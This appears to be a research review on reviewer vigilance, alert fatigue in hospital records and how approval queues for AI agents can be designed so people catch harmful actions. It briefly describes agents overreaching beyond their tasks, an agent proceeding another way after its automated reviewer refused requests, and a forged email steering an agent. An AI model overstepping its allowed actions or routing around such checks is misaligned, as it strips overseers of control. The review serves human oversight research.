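The size of the fall depended on the pace and the kind of judgement. When people judged symbols, such as digits, with everything they needed in view, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 0.5 at the fastest, roughly one item a second. When they compared a physical quality, such as brightness, with a remembered standard, it rose from near zero to about 1. When they compared symbols with something in memory, a slower pace did not reduce the fall. An approval prompt consists of symbols, so these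 results suggest that a slow queue may preserve sensitivity better if the prompt shows the user's instructions than if the reviewer has to remember them.

But part of the measured loss may not be real. Observers in these experiments raise few false alarms, so when their criterion rises, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can. The usual formulas then show a drop in d′ even if sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues (2016) tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the analysis included all the words, but not when it compared only the targets with these confusable words. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that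 false alarms near zero can create a spurious loss, but rejects the idea that sensitivity never falls.

A newer method avoids much of this problem by varying the strength of the signals. Researchers plot how often observers report a signal at each strength, which gives a psychometric curve. If observers become more reluctant to respond, they need a stronger signal, and the curve shifts sideways. If they become worse at telling signals from other things, the curve flattens. If their attention lapses, they miss some of even the most obvious signals, and the top of the curve drops.

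McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Later studies give the least support to the loss of sensitivity. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence for lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to data from 553 people doing a different task, and the results again pointed to the criterion and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* attributes the decline to changes in the criterion, lapses and guessing,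 with no loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also favour a change in the criterion as the explanation.

A loss of sensitivity therefore seems most likely in fast, difficult tasks. In slower tasks, people who have watched for a long time mostly need more evidence before they respond, or have briefly stopped paying attention.

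### Why does attention fade?

The most popular explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Grier (2003) points to research in which people rated vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, which is hard to explain if the tasks are merely dull. People also do worse when items arrive at irregular intervals, which fits the theory because regular timing lets them rest briefly between items. But the theory doesn't explain well why a telephone call, which isn't much of a rest, restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory qualitative and vague at best.

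Another view is that monotonous work provides too little stimulation, so the mind wanders. Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*, discuss a version in which people still have enough attention but lose control over where it goes. This fits the evidence for lapses and explains why interruptions help. High ratings of mental effort don't rule it out, since forcing oneself to keep watching something boring can be tiring. Stimulants also reduce the decline in people, and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders, which likewise detect fewer targets over time.

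Motivation may also change during a session. Someone who rarely finds anything gets little reward for trying hard, and may decide to save effort. Feedback helps, which fits this account, but feedback can also teach people what to look for. Mackworth's appeals to be attentive didn't work, which suggests that people can't simply choose to keep trying.

The rise in the criterion may have a simpler cause. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and argued that people start out expecting too many targets, report too many, and then adjust as they learn how rare targets are. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect as it develops. Other experiments support this, because people who first practised with frequent targets later detected more of them, whatever the prevalence was by then. A rest wouldn't reverse this part of the decline, since reviewers would come back with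 the same expectations.

These explanations are compatible. Expectations best explain the stricter criterion, mind-wandering best explains the lapses, and limited resources best explain why performance is worse when the pace is fast and irregular.

### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Mackworth's observers looked for signals themselves, whereas a reviewer supervises a system that is usually right and so has a further reason to stop checking. Researchers who study aircraft automation call this complacency.

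In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system for failures. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected substantially fewer failures than the other group. Both groups had been watching for the same time, so time alone can't explain the difference. People seem to have learned that the steady system needed less checking.

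Detection fell only when people had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

Repeated failures remind people to check a system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) removed these reminders in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* by having the automation fail only once, in the first or last ten minutes of a 30-minute session. More people caught the early failure than the late one when they had a simple task or a complex set of tasks. Those with a single complex monitoring task did equally well in both periods, so half an hour of watching does not always cause a decline.

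In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't report and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Instructions and training didn't reliably prevent this bias.

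Giving people some of the work back may help. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people monitored automation better when it sometimes handed a task back to them. Monitoring improved whether a plan or the person's own performance triggered the change.

### Has anyone tested this with current AI?

Recent experiments confirm that people rely too much on AI, but provide less evidence about the effect of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed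 small but important errors in an agent's log of its work. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied improved during the session, resolving 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Their physiological arousal, measured by a smartwatch, gradually declined over the same period. Between the two halves, the researchers showed the programmers how their first three solutions had performed. This feedback, or simple practice, more than made up for any harm from the longer session.

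People may also get better at judging the system as a whole. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, participants monitored an aid that became less reliable without warning. The longer they monitored it, the smaller the deterioration they could detect. But participants whose aid started at 90% reliability needed a larger deterioration before they reported a failure than the other group did. The aid's early success made them slower to suspect it, much as constant reliability did in the 1993 study.

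None of these experiments varied only how long people supervised an AI system, so there is little direct evidence for a vigilance decrement in approval work.

### From the clock to the queue

Approval queues remove one of the main causes of misses in Mackworth's task. The double step lasted only a moment, so an observer who was daydreaming missed it. The €480 payment stays in the queue if the shop owner daydreams for a minute. The lapse delays the answer, and leads to a miss only if the owner clicks "approve" while thinking about something else. A stricter criterion applies more readily to approval queues, because it affects the answer however long the request has been waiting.

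Reviewers can also usually set their own pace and take the short rests that irregular timing prevented laboratory observers from taking. Airport security officers are a closer comparison than radar operators because they have to decide about every bag. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had officers screen simulated cabin baggage for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others without. Performance didn't fall in either group. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which officers inspected images for up to an hour at a time. CASRA (2023), a Swiss airport security research organisation, says the results suggest that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes are feasible if officers can stop when their concentration fades.

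The effect of interruptions is harder to judge. A telephone call helped Mackworth's observers, so a reviewer who regularly leaves the queue to do something else may come back more alert. But a programmer who answers prompts while writing code is doing two things at once, as people were when they became complacent in the automation experiments. For this programmer, never giving the prompts full attention is probably a bigger risk than a long watch.

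Vigilance research suggests another way notices might do harm. In laboratory tasks, people detect fewer signals when background events arrive faster, even if those events need no response. The effect remains when researchers add signals to keep prevalence constant, so rarity can't fully explain it. A stream of notices could therefore tire a reviewer as well as make harmful actions a smaller share of the queue. However, laboratory observers had to inspect each background event to tell whether it was a signal. A reviewer who can recognise "Backup finished" as a notice at a glance has much less to inspect.

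The prevalence effect also occurs when people don't have to answer every item. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025), people watched 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and responded only when one stayed faint for too long. They performed worse when the probability of a target event was 25% than when it was 75%. This makes it more plausible that items needing no answer can lower a reviewer's expectations, although harmful actions are likely to be far rarer than 25%.

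Paavola and Moore also asked half the participants to respond to an occasional red circle, a task inspired by a lifeguarding practice. This narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones. An extra task meant to keep people alert can instead take attention away from the main one.

### Time, repetition or trust?

In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate fell from about 17% to 5% by the fiftieth prompt. By then, a tester had worked for longer, dismissed more boxes that looked alike, and seen the agent make more harmless requests. Leaving aside any differences between the testers, the fall could therefore come from elapsed time, habituation or learned trust.

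The size of the fall doesn't show whether time spent watching caused it. Hit rates in the three classic vigilance curves fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.55 on the z scale used to calculate d′. The same shift would reduce 17% to roughly 7–9%, so an ordinary vigilance decrement could account for most of the drop if it applied in full. How fully it should apply depends partly on how long the testers had been working. Anthropic doesn't report this, but at one prompt every ten seconds, 50 prompts would take only about eight minutes.

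Learned trust is an equally plausible explanation. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Such a user expects fewer harmful requests and so needs stronger evidence before flagging one (a higher criterion), whereas habituation could set in even if the user distrusted the agent.

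An experiment could separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time. Each would predict a different pattern.

| Change to the session | If elapsed time matters | If habituation matters | If learned trust matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50 prompts, spread over twice the time | More misses | No more misses | No change |
| New prompt design halfway through | No change | Fewer misses | No change |
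| Unfamiliar agent halfway through, same prompt design | No change | No change | Fewer misses |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because a new design might also make a drowsy reviewer more alert, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's observers, and slower prompts would leave more time to rest. The researchers would need to plant the dangerous command at several points after each change to see whether any improvement lasted.

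## What have hospitals learned from inboxes that mix information with results needing action?

Doctors overlook important test results in the crowded inboxes of electronic health records, the software that holds patients' files. These inboxes list abnormal results alongside messages that need no response, and they are the longest-running real example of a mixed queue. Some hospitals have reduced the number of messages, but a nationwide effort to do so in the United States did not measure whether doctors then overlooked fewer results.

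Overlooking a test result is different from approving a harmful action. A patient can go untreated if an abnormal result is ignored, whereas ignoring an approval request usually just delays the action. Drug-safety alerts are closer to approval prompts because they appear after a doctor has chosen a drug, and clicking "override" lets the order go ahead.

### What fills the inbox?

Murphy and colleagues (2016) counted the notifications that 46 primary care doctors and 46 specialists received over 125 workdays in 2015 at three large practices in Texas. According to NEJM Journal Watch, primary care doctors received 77 per full workday and specialists 29. About 20% of the primary care notifications, or 15 a day, were test results. Earlier research had found that clinicians spend an average of 52 seconds on each message, so 77 would take about 67 minutes. The inboxes may have been fuller than these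 counts suggest, because the researchers counted only notifications with new information, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Research EHR Notifications Add Burden to Docs Workdays*.

Doctors don't treat all inbox messages alike. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 alerts. Of these, 445 only gave information, and the other 171 recommended a test or a change in medication.

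| Kind of alert | Number | Doctor immediately opened the patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 445 | 28% |
| Recommended a test | 140 | 47% |
| Recommended a medication change | 31 | 55% |

This suggests that people can respond differently to notices and requests in one stream. According to signal detection theory, that should limit the damage from mixing them. But after about half of the recommendations, doctors did not immediately open the patient's record, and they typically kept those alerts on screen for only 15 seconds. Some may have known the patient well enough to decide without the record, or come back to it later.

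### How often do doctors miss a result?

The best-known figures come from a survey of primary care clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. Singh and colleagues (2013) invited 5,001 clinicians to take part between June and November 2010, and 2,590 replied. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013), respondents reported a median of 63 alerts a day. Almost 70% said they received more alerts than they could manage effectively, and 29.8% said that in the past year they had missed abnormal results and so delayed a patient's care.

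The 29.8% is the share of doctors who reported missing results, not the share of results missed. A doctor who received 15 test results a day, as in Texas, would see more than 3,000 in a year, and could be counted for missing just one. However, the figure may leave out some doctors, because they can't report a missed result that they never found out about.

Clinicians who said they had more alerts than they could manage had about twice the odds of reporting a missed result that delayed care (odds ratio 2.20, 95% interval 1.37 to 3.52). But the number of alerts they reported receiving each day did not predict missed results. Clinicians may estimate that number badly, or the same number may be manageable for one clinician and not for another. It is also possible that some clinicians missed a result first and felt overloaded afterward because of it.

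Other features of the system did predict misses. Clinicians who found the software easy to use were less likely to report a missed result that delayed care (odds ratio 0.64), while those who worried about passing alerts to a covering colleague were more likely to report one (1.86). Singh and colleagues warned that cutting the number of alerts might not be enough by itself.

*Tracking Health Care Team Response to Electronic Health Record Asynchronous Alerts* (Sandford, Fouayzi and colleagues, 2016) used software logs, which don't depend on memory, to follow 799 automated messages about patients aged 65 or over who had recently left a Massachusetts hospital. Each message raised a concern about a change in medication that called for prompt action. The patient's own doctor opened 47.1% of them within one business day. Another 41.1% were not opened by anyone within 24 hours.

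Doctors with fuller inboxes were slower to open these messages. The quarter of doctors with the smallest inboxes opened 61.8% of them within a day. Volume may cause some of the delay, but part of the pattern would exist anyway, because a doctor who rarely checks the inbox will have more messages waiting in it. A better test would compare how quickly the same doctor opens messages on days when many arrive and on days when few do.

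Individual cases show how the volume of notifications can contribute to missed results. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* examined the causes of delayed diagnoses in the VA. One clinician who was covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Another processed several test results at once and overlooked a positive stool test, so the patient didn't get a follow-up colonoscopy. These cases can't show how much volume raises the risk, because the investigators looked only at patients whose diagnosis was delayed.

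Some results go unanswered because they never reach anyone available to act on them, not because a reviewer's attention lapsed. In the same investigations, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave whose inbox nobody was covering. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes a clinic system in which many positive screening tests for hidden blood in the stool had no recorded follow-up. The researchers found that the notification software was misconfigured, so some doctors never received the results. After the error was corrected, far fewer tests lacked follow-up. Someone investigating a missed approval request should likewise first check that the request reached the reviewer.

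### Removing the messages that need no action

In 2017, the VA started a national programme to reduce low-value notifications, such as messages that a patient had missed an appointment. Each facility chose which notifications to make mandatory, based on national and local priorities, and trained primary care clinicians to switch off optional ones they didn't need. The programme concentrated on duplicates and on notifications that clinicians had to read but didn't need to act on.

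*Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (2023) reports that average daily notifications per clinician across 138 facilities fell only 11%, from 128 to 114. At 52 seconds each, this would save about 12 minutes a day and leave around 99 minutes of work. Results varied widely between facilities. Notifications fell at about half of them, including 20 where the average dropped from 159 a day to 83. They increased at about a fifth, perhaps because some facilities had already cut their notifications and then had to add mandatory ones back.

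The programme's evaluators counted notifications but not missed results. The 2023 study used staff surveys to test whether clinicians became less burned out. Burnout fell, but changes in notification volume did not predict by how much. At facilities where volume hardly changed, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.1% to 43.8%.

One explanation in the study is that clinicians had spent little time on the removed notifications or were already ignoring them. If so, deleting them may have freed little attention for the rest of the inbox. But burnout is a poor measure of how many results clinicians miss, because a clinician could feel just as exhausted after the change and still miss fewer.

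Having staff sort messages before they reach the doctor may not save the doctor much time. *Assessment of EHR Efficiency Tools and Resources Associated with Physician Time* compared 115 primary care doctors and found that neither message triage nor a shared message pool was associated with a significant difference in inbox time. Busier practices may have been quicker to adopt these tools, which would hide a benefit. The study also did not measure missed results.

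### Is overriding a drug alert a mistake?

Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to the range cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, even though the system classed the drug interactions as very severe. A single combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts.

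A high override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't by itself show carelessness. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant to the patient. But the doctor had not acted in the cases that did justify action, so overrides can be mostly sensible and still include real misses.

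Some doctors override an alert while following its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. The software recorded these as overrides because the order went ahead. An approval log could be similarly misleading if a user approved a command and then immediately limited what it could do.

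### Repeated alerts or too much work?

Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or habituation better explains why clinicians dismiss alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and the typical clinician accepted about 19% of them.

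Clinicians accepted reminders less often when they received more of them per visit and when a larger share were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% interval 18% to 40%), and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% lower rate. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference to how often they accepted reminders.

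The first of these results may reflect limited time in a visit more than a loss of attention. If a clinician has time to act on only one reminder per visit, the acceptance rate is 33% with three reminders and 25% with four. That relative drop of a quarter is close to the 30% that Ancker and colleagues found, even though the clinician does as much as before. The study also compared different clinicians, so it can't show what would happen if one clinician received fewer reminders.

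Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts. After clinicians overrode a drug alert once, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Habituation could explain this, but the first override may also have been sensible, and the reason for it may still have applied at the next visit. The researchers could not review all of the more than one million alerts to find which overrides were wrong. They used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because earlier research suggested that repeats seldom give a doctor new information.

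Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians grew used to new alerts. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one drew responses that peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. By contrast, in an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

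Generalization of habituation, in which people who are used to one alert also pay less attention to new ones that look like it, could reconcile the two findings. The New York clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so the format of a new reminder may have been familiar from its first day, leaving little room for a further decline. The researchers acknowledge that heavy exposure to alerts may have hidden such an effect.

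Ancker and colleagues describe an earlier study that bears more directly on mixing. Expert reviewers judged which overrides of alerts about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner, were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. The study measured mistakes, whereas an override rate also counts appropriate overrides. But the study was small, and patients whose prescriptions trigger many alerts at once may also be harder to treat.

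### Does sorting alerts by severity help?

Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic hospitals in the same health system that used the same database of drug interactions. Only one sorted its alerts into three levels. There, a level 1 alert was a "hard stop", meaning that the doctor could not continue with the order, and a level 2 alert required some response. Level 3 alerts were for information only, as Paterno explains in an earlier thesis on the same type of system, *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (2006).

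Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009) gives the acceptance rates.

| Severity | Accepted at the hospital with levels | Accepted at the hospital without levels |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100% | 34% |
| Level 2 | 29% | 10% |

The level 1 result doesn't measure attention, because doctors at the first hospital couldn't override those alerts. Doctors at the other hospital went ahead with about two-thirds of the orders that triggered the same alerts, which shows what a hard stop can prevent. A hard stop is only practical when the danger is rare and the software can identify it reliably. Level 1 alerts were 0.2% of all alerts at the hospital that used them. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a rule that blocks certain actions outright, so that the reviewer no longer decides on them.

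Level 2 is the more interesting comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override these alerts. But sources disagree about whether the second hospital's alerts interrupted doctors. Patient Safety Solutions says they didn't interrupt them at all. If so, the gap may only mean that people respond more often to an alert that requires a response. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same comparison, suggests that doctors at the first hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That implies the second hospital interrupted doctors more often. If so, sorting alerts may have made the first hospital's remaining interruptions more effective.

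The hospitals also had different doctors and patients, and their doctors may have had different habits before one hospital introduced the levels. Comparing acceptance rates before and after the change would have helped to rule this out. The acceptance rates also don't show how many level 2 alerts deserved to be accepted, so the hospital with levels may have prevented more dangerous orders, more harmless ones, or both.

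The order software at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore showed drug-interaction, allergy and duplicate-prescription alerts in one window, in the same font and colour. In January 2014, the hospital stopped showing alerts for interactions of intermediate severity but kept those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after, looking mainly at orders that triggered a single alert.

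| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate prescription | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. Suppose they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. With roughly the same number of severe alerts in both periods, the overall rate before the change would have been 2.1%, which is what the hospital recorded. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the overall rate even if doctors were no more attentive. The researchers could not separate the two severities in the earlier data, and they concede that the rate for severe alerts may not have changed.

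Duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital didn't change their rules. If doctors had been ignoring them because there were so many interaction alerts, acceptance should have risen after the change. It stayed the same for duplicates and fell for allergies. The comparison isn't perfect, since some of these alerts had previously shared a window with an intermediate interaction alert and so counted as single alerts only after the change. Doctors also still saw many alerts, with 16% of medication orders triggering at least one, down from 25.6%.

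Sorting alerts by severity also depends on grading the severity correctly. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. It points out that database vendors grade interactions for a generic patient because they don't know the individual patient's circumstances. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, a 2026 comparison of three databases, still calls for a universal way to classify severity. An alert graded too low could be worse than an ungraded one if doctors learn to ignore the lower levels.

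### Has thinning or sorting alerts protected patients?

Recent work adds more examples of hospitals reducing alerts but little evidence about harm. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a hospital that began with its most frequent alerts. "When an alert fires now, caregivers pay attention," one staff member said. This is encouraging, but it is one person's impression of their own hospital's project. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, concludes that only single-site studies have shown severity levels, required justifications and automatic suppression of alerts to be feasible.

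Reducing alerts could also do harm. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, doctors cancelled 398 orders after a single interaction alert in the earlier period and 175 in the later one. Some of the cancellations that no longer happened may have been needless, but others may have protected a patient. Even when doctors override an alert, it can prompt them to watch the patient more closely, and removing the alert removes that benefit. The researchers did not measure drug injuries, so they can't say whether patients were safer before or after the change.

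Harm is hard to study because most missed results don't cause any. In *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, a 2026 survey at a children's hospital, 11 of 25 senior doctors and trainee specialists said they had missed a result in the past year. Only two of the 11 agreed that this had delayed a patient's care. The researchers who corrected the faulty notifications about stool tests found no patient whose cancer diagnosis had been delayed. A hospital would therefore need to follow many more patients to detect a change in harm than a change in missed results.

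Missed results are easier to count, especially if the software records each message's category. I.M. Matters' *Lessening EHR burden through alert, message settings* (2025) recommends that vendors log alerts and messages by category as a standard feature, so hospitals can find and remove the low-value ones. If a hospital linked such logs to records of follow-up care, it could remove notices for some doctors before others and check whether the first group then missed fewer abnormal results.

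## Does sorting AI requests by type help reviewers catch the harmful ones?

There is little evidence that sorting an approval queue makes people better at refusing harmful actions. In the most direct experiment, people refused slightly fewer unwanted actions after a model took over the routine requests. Sorting may still protect people if the software blocks dangerous actions by itself, but any harmful action it misclassifies as safe goes ahead without review.

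### Ways to sort a queue

Queue typing means sorting items by kind, so that notices and decision requests arrive separately or look different. The simplest method is to give each kind its own list, such as one each for the notifications, questions and reviews that Chase describes. Software can separate notices from requests almost without error, because only requests wait for an answer.

Designers can also make requests look different from notices, which reduced the carry-over from notices to warnings in the experiments by Vance and colleagues.

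Systems can also change what the reviewer has to do. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required them to watch it work, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand the action back to a person who can change its details. LangChain's software lets developers decide, for each tool an agent uses, whether the reviewer can approve, edit or reject the action.

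Software can handle low-risk items automatically. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "Approval Gate" that forbids some actions, permits others and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage they could do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar approach, in which everyday low-risk actions run freely and riskier ones stop for review. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

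Automatic handling is now the default in some leading products. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. The product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex works similarly. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, its automated reviewer refused seven requests. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases, so only three requests reached the user.

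Separate lists and distinct designs leave reviewers with just as many requests to answer, whereas automatic handling also removes harmless requests.

### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which may mean that they look harder at requests that differ from the routine ones. A plan covers many steps and requires the user to judge an approach, while a permission prompt usually concerns one command.

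But users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, or to ask for changes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists planning as a separate mode, so people who see plans may have chosen that mode for work they wanted to check closely.

Anthropic could test whether users review plans better than permission prompts by putting the same harmful step in each and comparing how often users object. Even a perfect review of the plan wouldn't catch a harmful action that the agent adds later, for example after reading a forged email.

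### Eighteen actions and three ways to approve them

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two kinds of sorting on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Everyone supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it proposed 18 actions while handling email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly about the trip, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

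One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on ten actions after a language model had cleared the other eight, all of which were required. A third group wrote standing rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could allow the actions in a category, forbid them or make the assistant ask every time. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

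| Design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model clears routine actions | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person's own category rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

All seven overreach actions still reached the person, so the model made no dangerous sorting errors. But people did not block more overreach, even though removing routine prompts should have helped if those prompts use up attention that people would otherwise give to the rest. They did spend more time on each remaining prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, though this may only be because the quickest decisions were gone.

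Signal detection theory also predicts an improvement. Removing eight harmless requests raised the share of overreach among the requests from 39% to 70%, which should have made people more willing to refuse. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach and refused 5.9% of the required actions, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.8. The formula for the best criterion predicts that, with the new mix of requests, they would block about 83% of the overreach. They would block about 75% if they shifted their criterion by only 60% of the predicted amount, roughly as people did in the luggage and driving experiments.

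One possible explanation is that the routine actions stayed on the screen, marked as handled automatically, so people still saw all 18 actions. In effect, the experiment turned eight decision requests into notices. If people based their expectations on the whole stream, overreach would have seemed as common to them as before.

### Why this is a weak test

The result counts against the idea that people always review better when they get fewer prompts. But overreach was so common in the experiment that there was little or no low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss rare targets) for sorting to reduce. Removing nine-tenths of the harmless requests from a queue where 1% of requests are harmful would multiply the odds that a remaining request is harmful by ten, whereas the odds rose less than fourfold in Yan's experiment.

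The session was also short, at no more than 18 prompts per person, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more. People seem to judge prevalence over about 48 items, so Yan's participants may not have had time to adjust.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation from Yan's published intervals, removing routine prompts could have lowered the share of overreach blocked by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 6.

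Some of the overreach may not have been harmful either. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which they hadn't requested but might have welcomed. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of overreach, compared with 60% when a model had cleared the routine actions. The pattern is the same, but participants weren't risking their own money or data, so they may have been more lenient than they would be in real life.

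### Why people's own rules didn't help

People who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan added more people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was 25 points among people assigned at random.

Few of the rules decided in advance whether to approve an action. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Every action involving private information was overreach, yet only 10 of the 35 people forbade such actions and 23 chose "ask". People didn't know which cases would come up, so a firm rule may have seemed too blunt.

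Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People in this group approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Part of that difference may arise because people with a "never" rule weren't asked about the actions it blocked. But this can't explain the 20-point gap in blocking, which already counts those actions as blocked.

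The experiment can't show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have assumed that an assistant following their rules would only ask about reasonable things. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so that feeling didn't reliably indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

Programmers who face many prompts often write automatic approval rules that are too permissive. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version allowed any shell command to run without approval. Another 43% had a rule allowing a program such as Python. Such a rule is nearly as broad, because a Python script can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. These rules remove harmful commands from the queue along with harmless ones. Claude Code now ignores the broadest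 rules while auto mode is on.

### Showing more about fewer requests

A shorter queue would leave reviewers more time for each request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the displays that reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to as little as 24% also took more time and effort.

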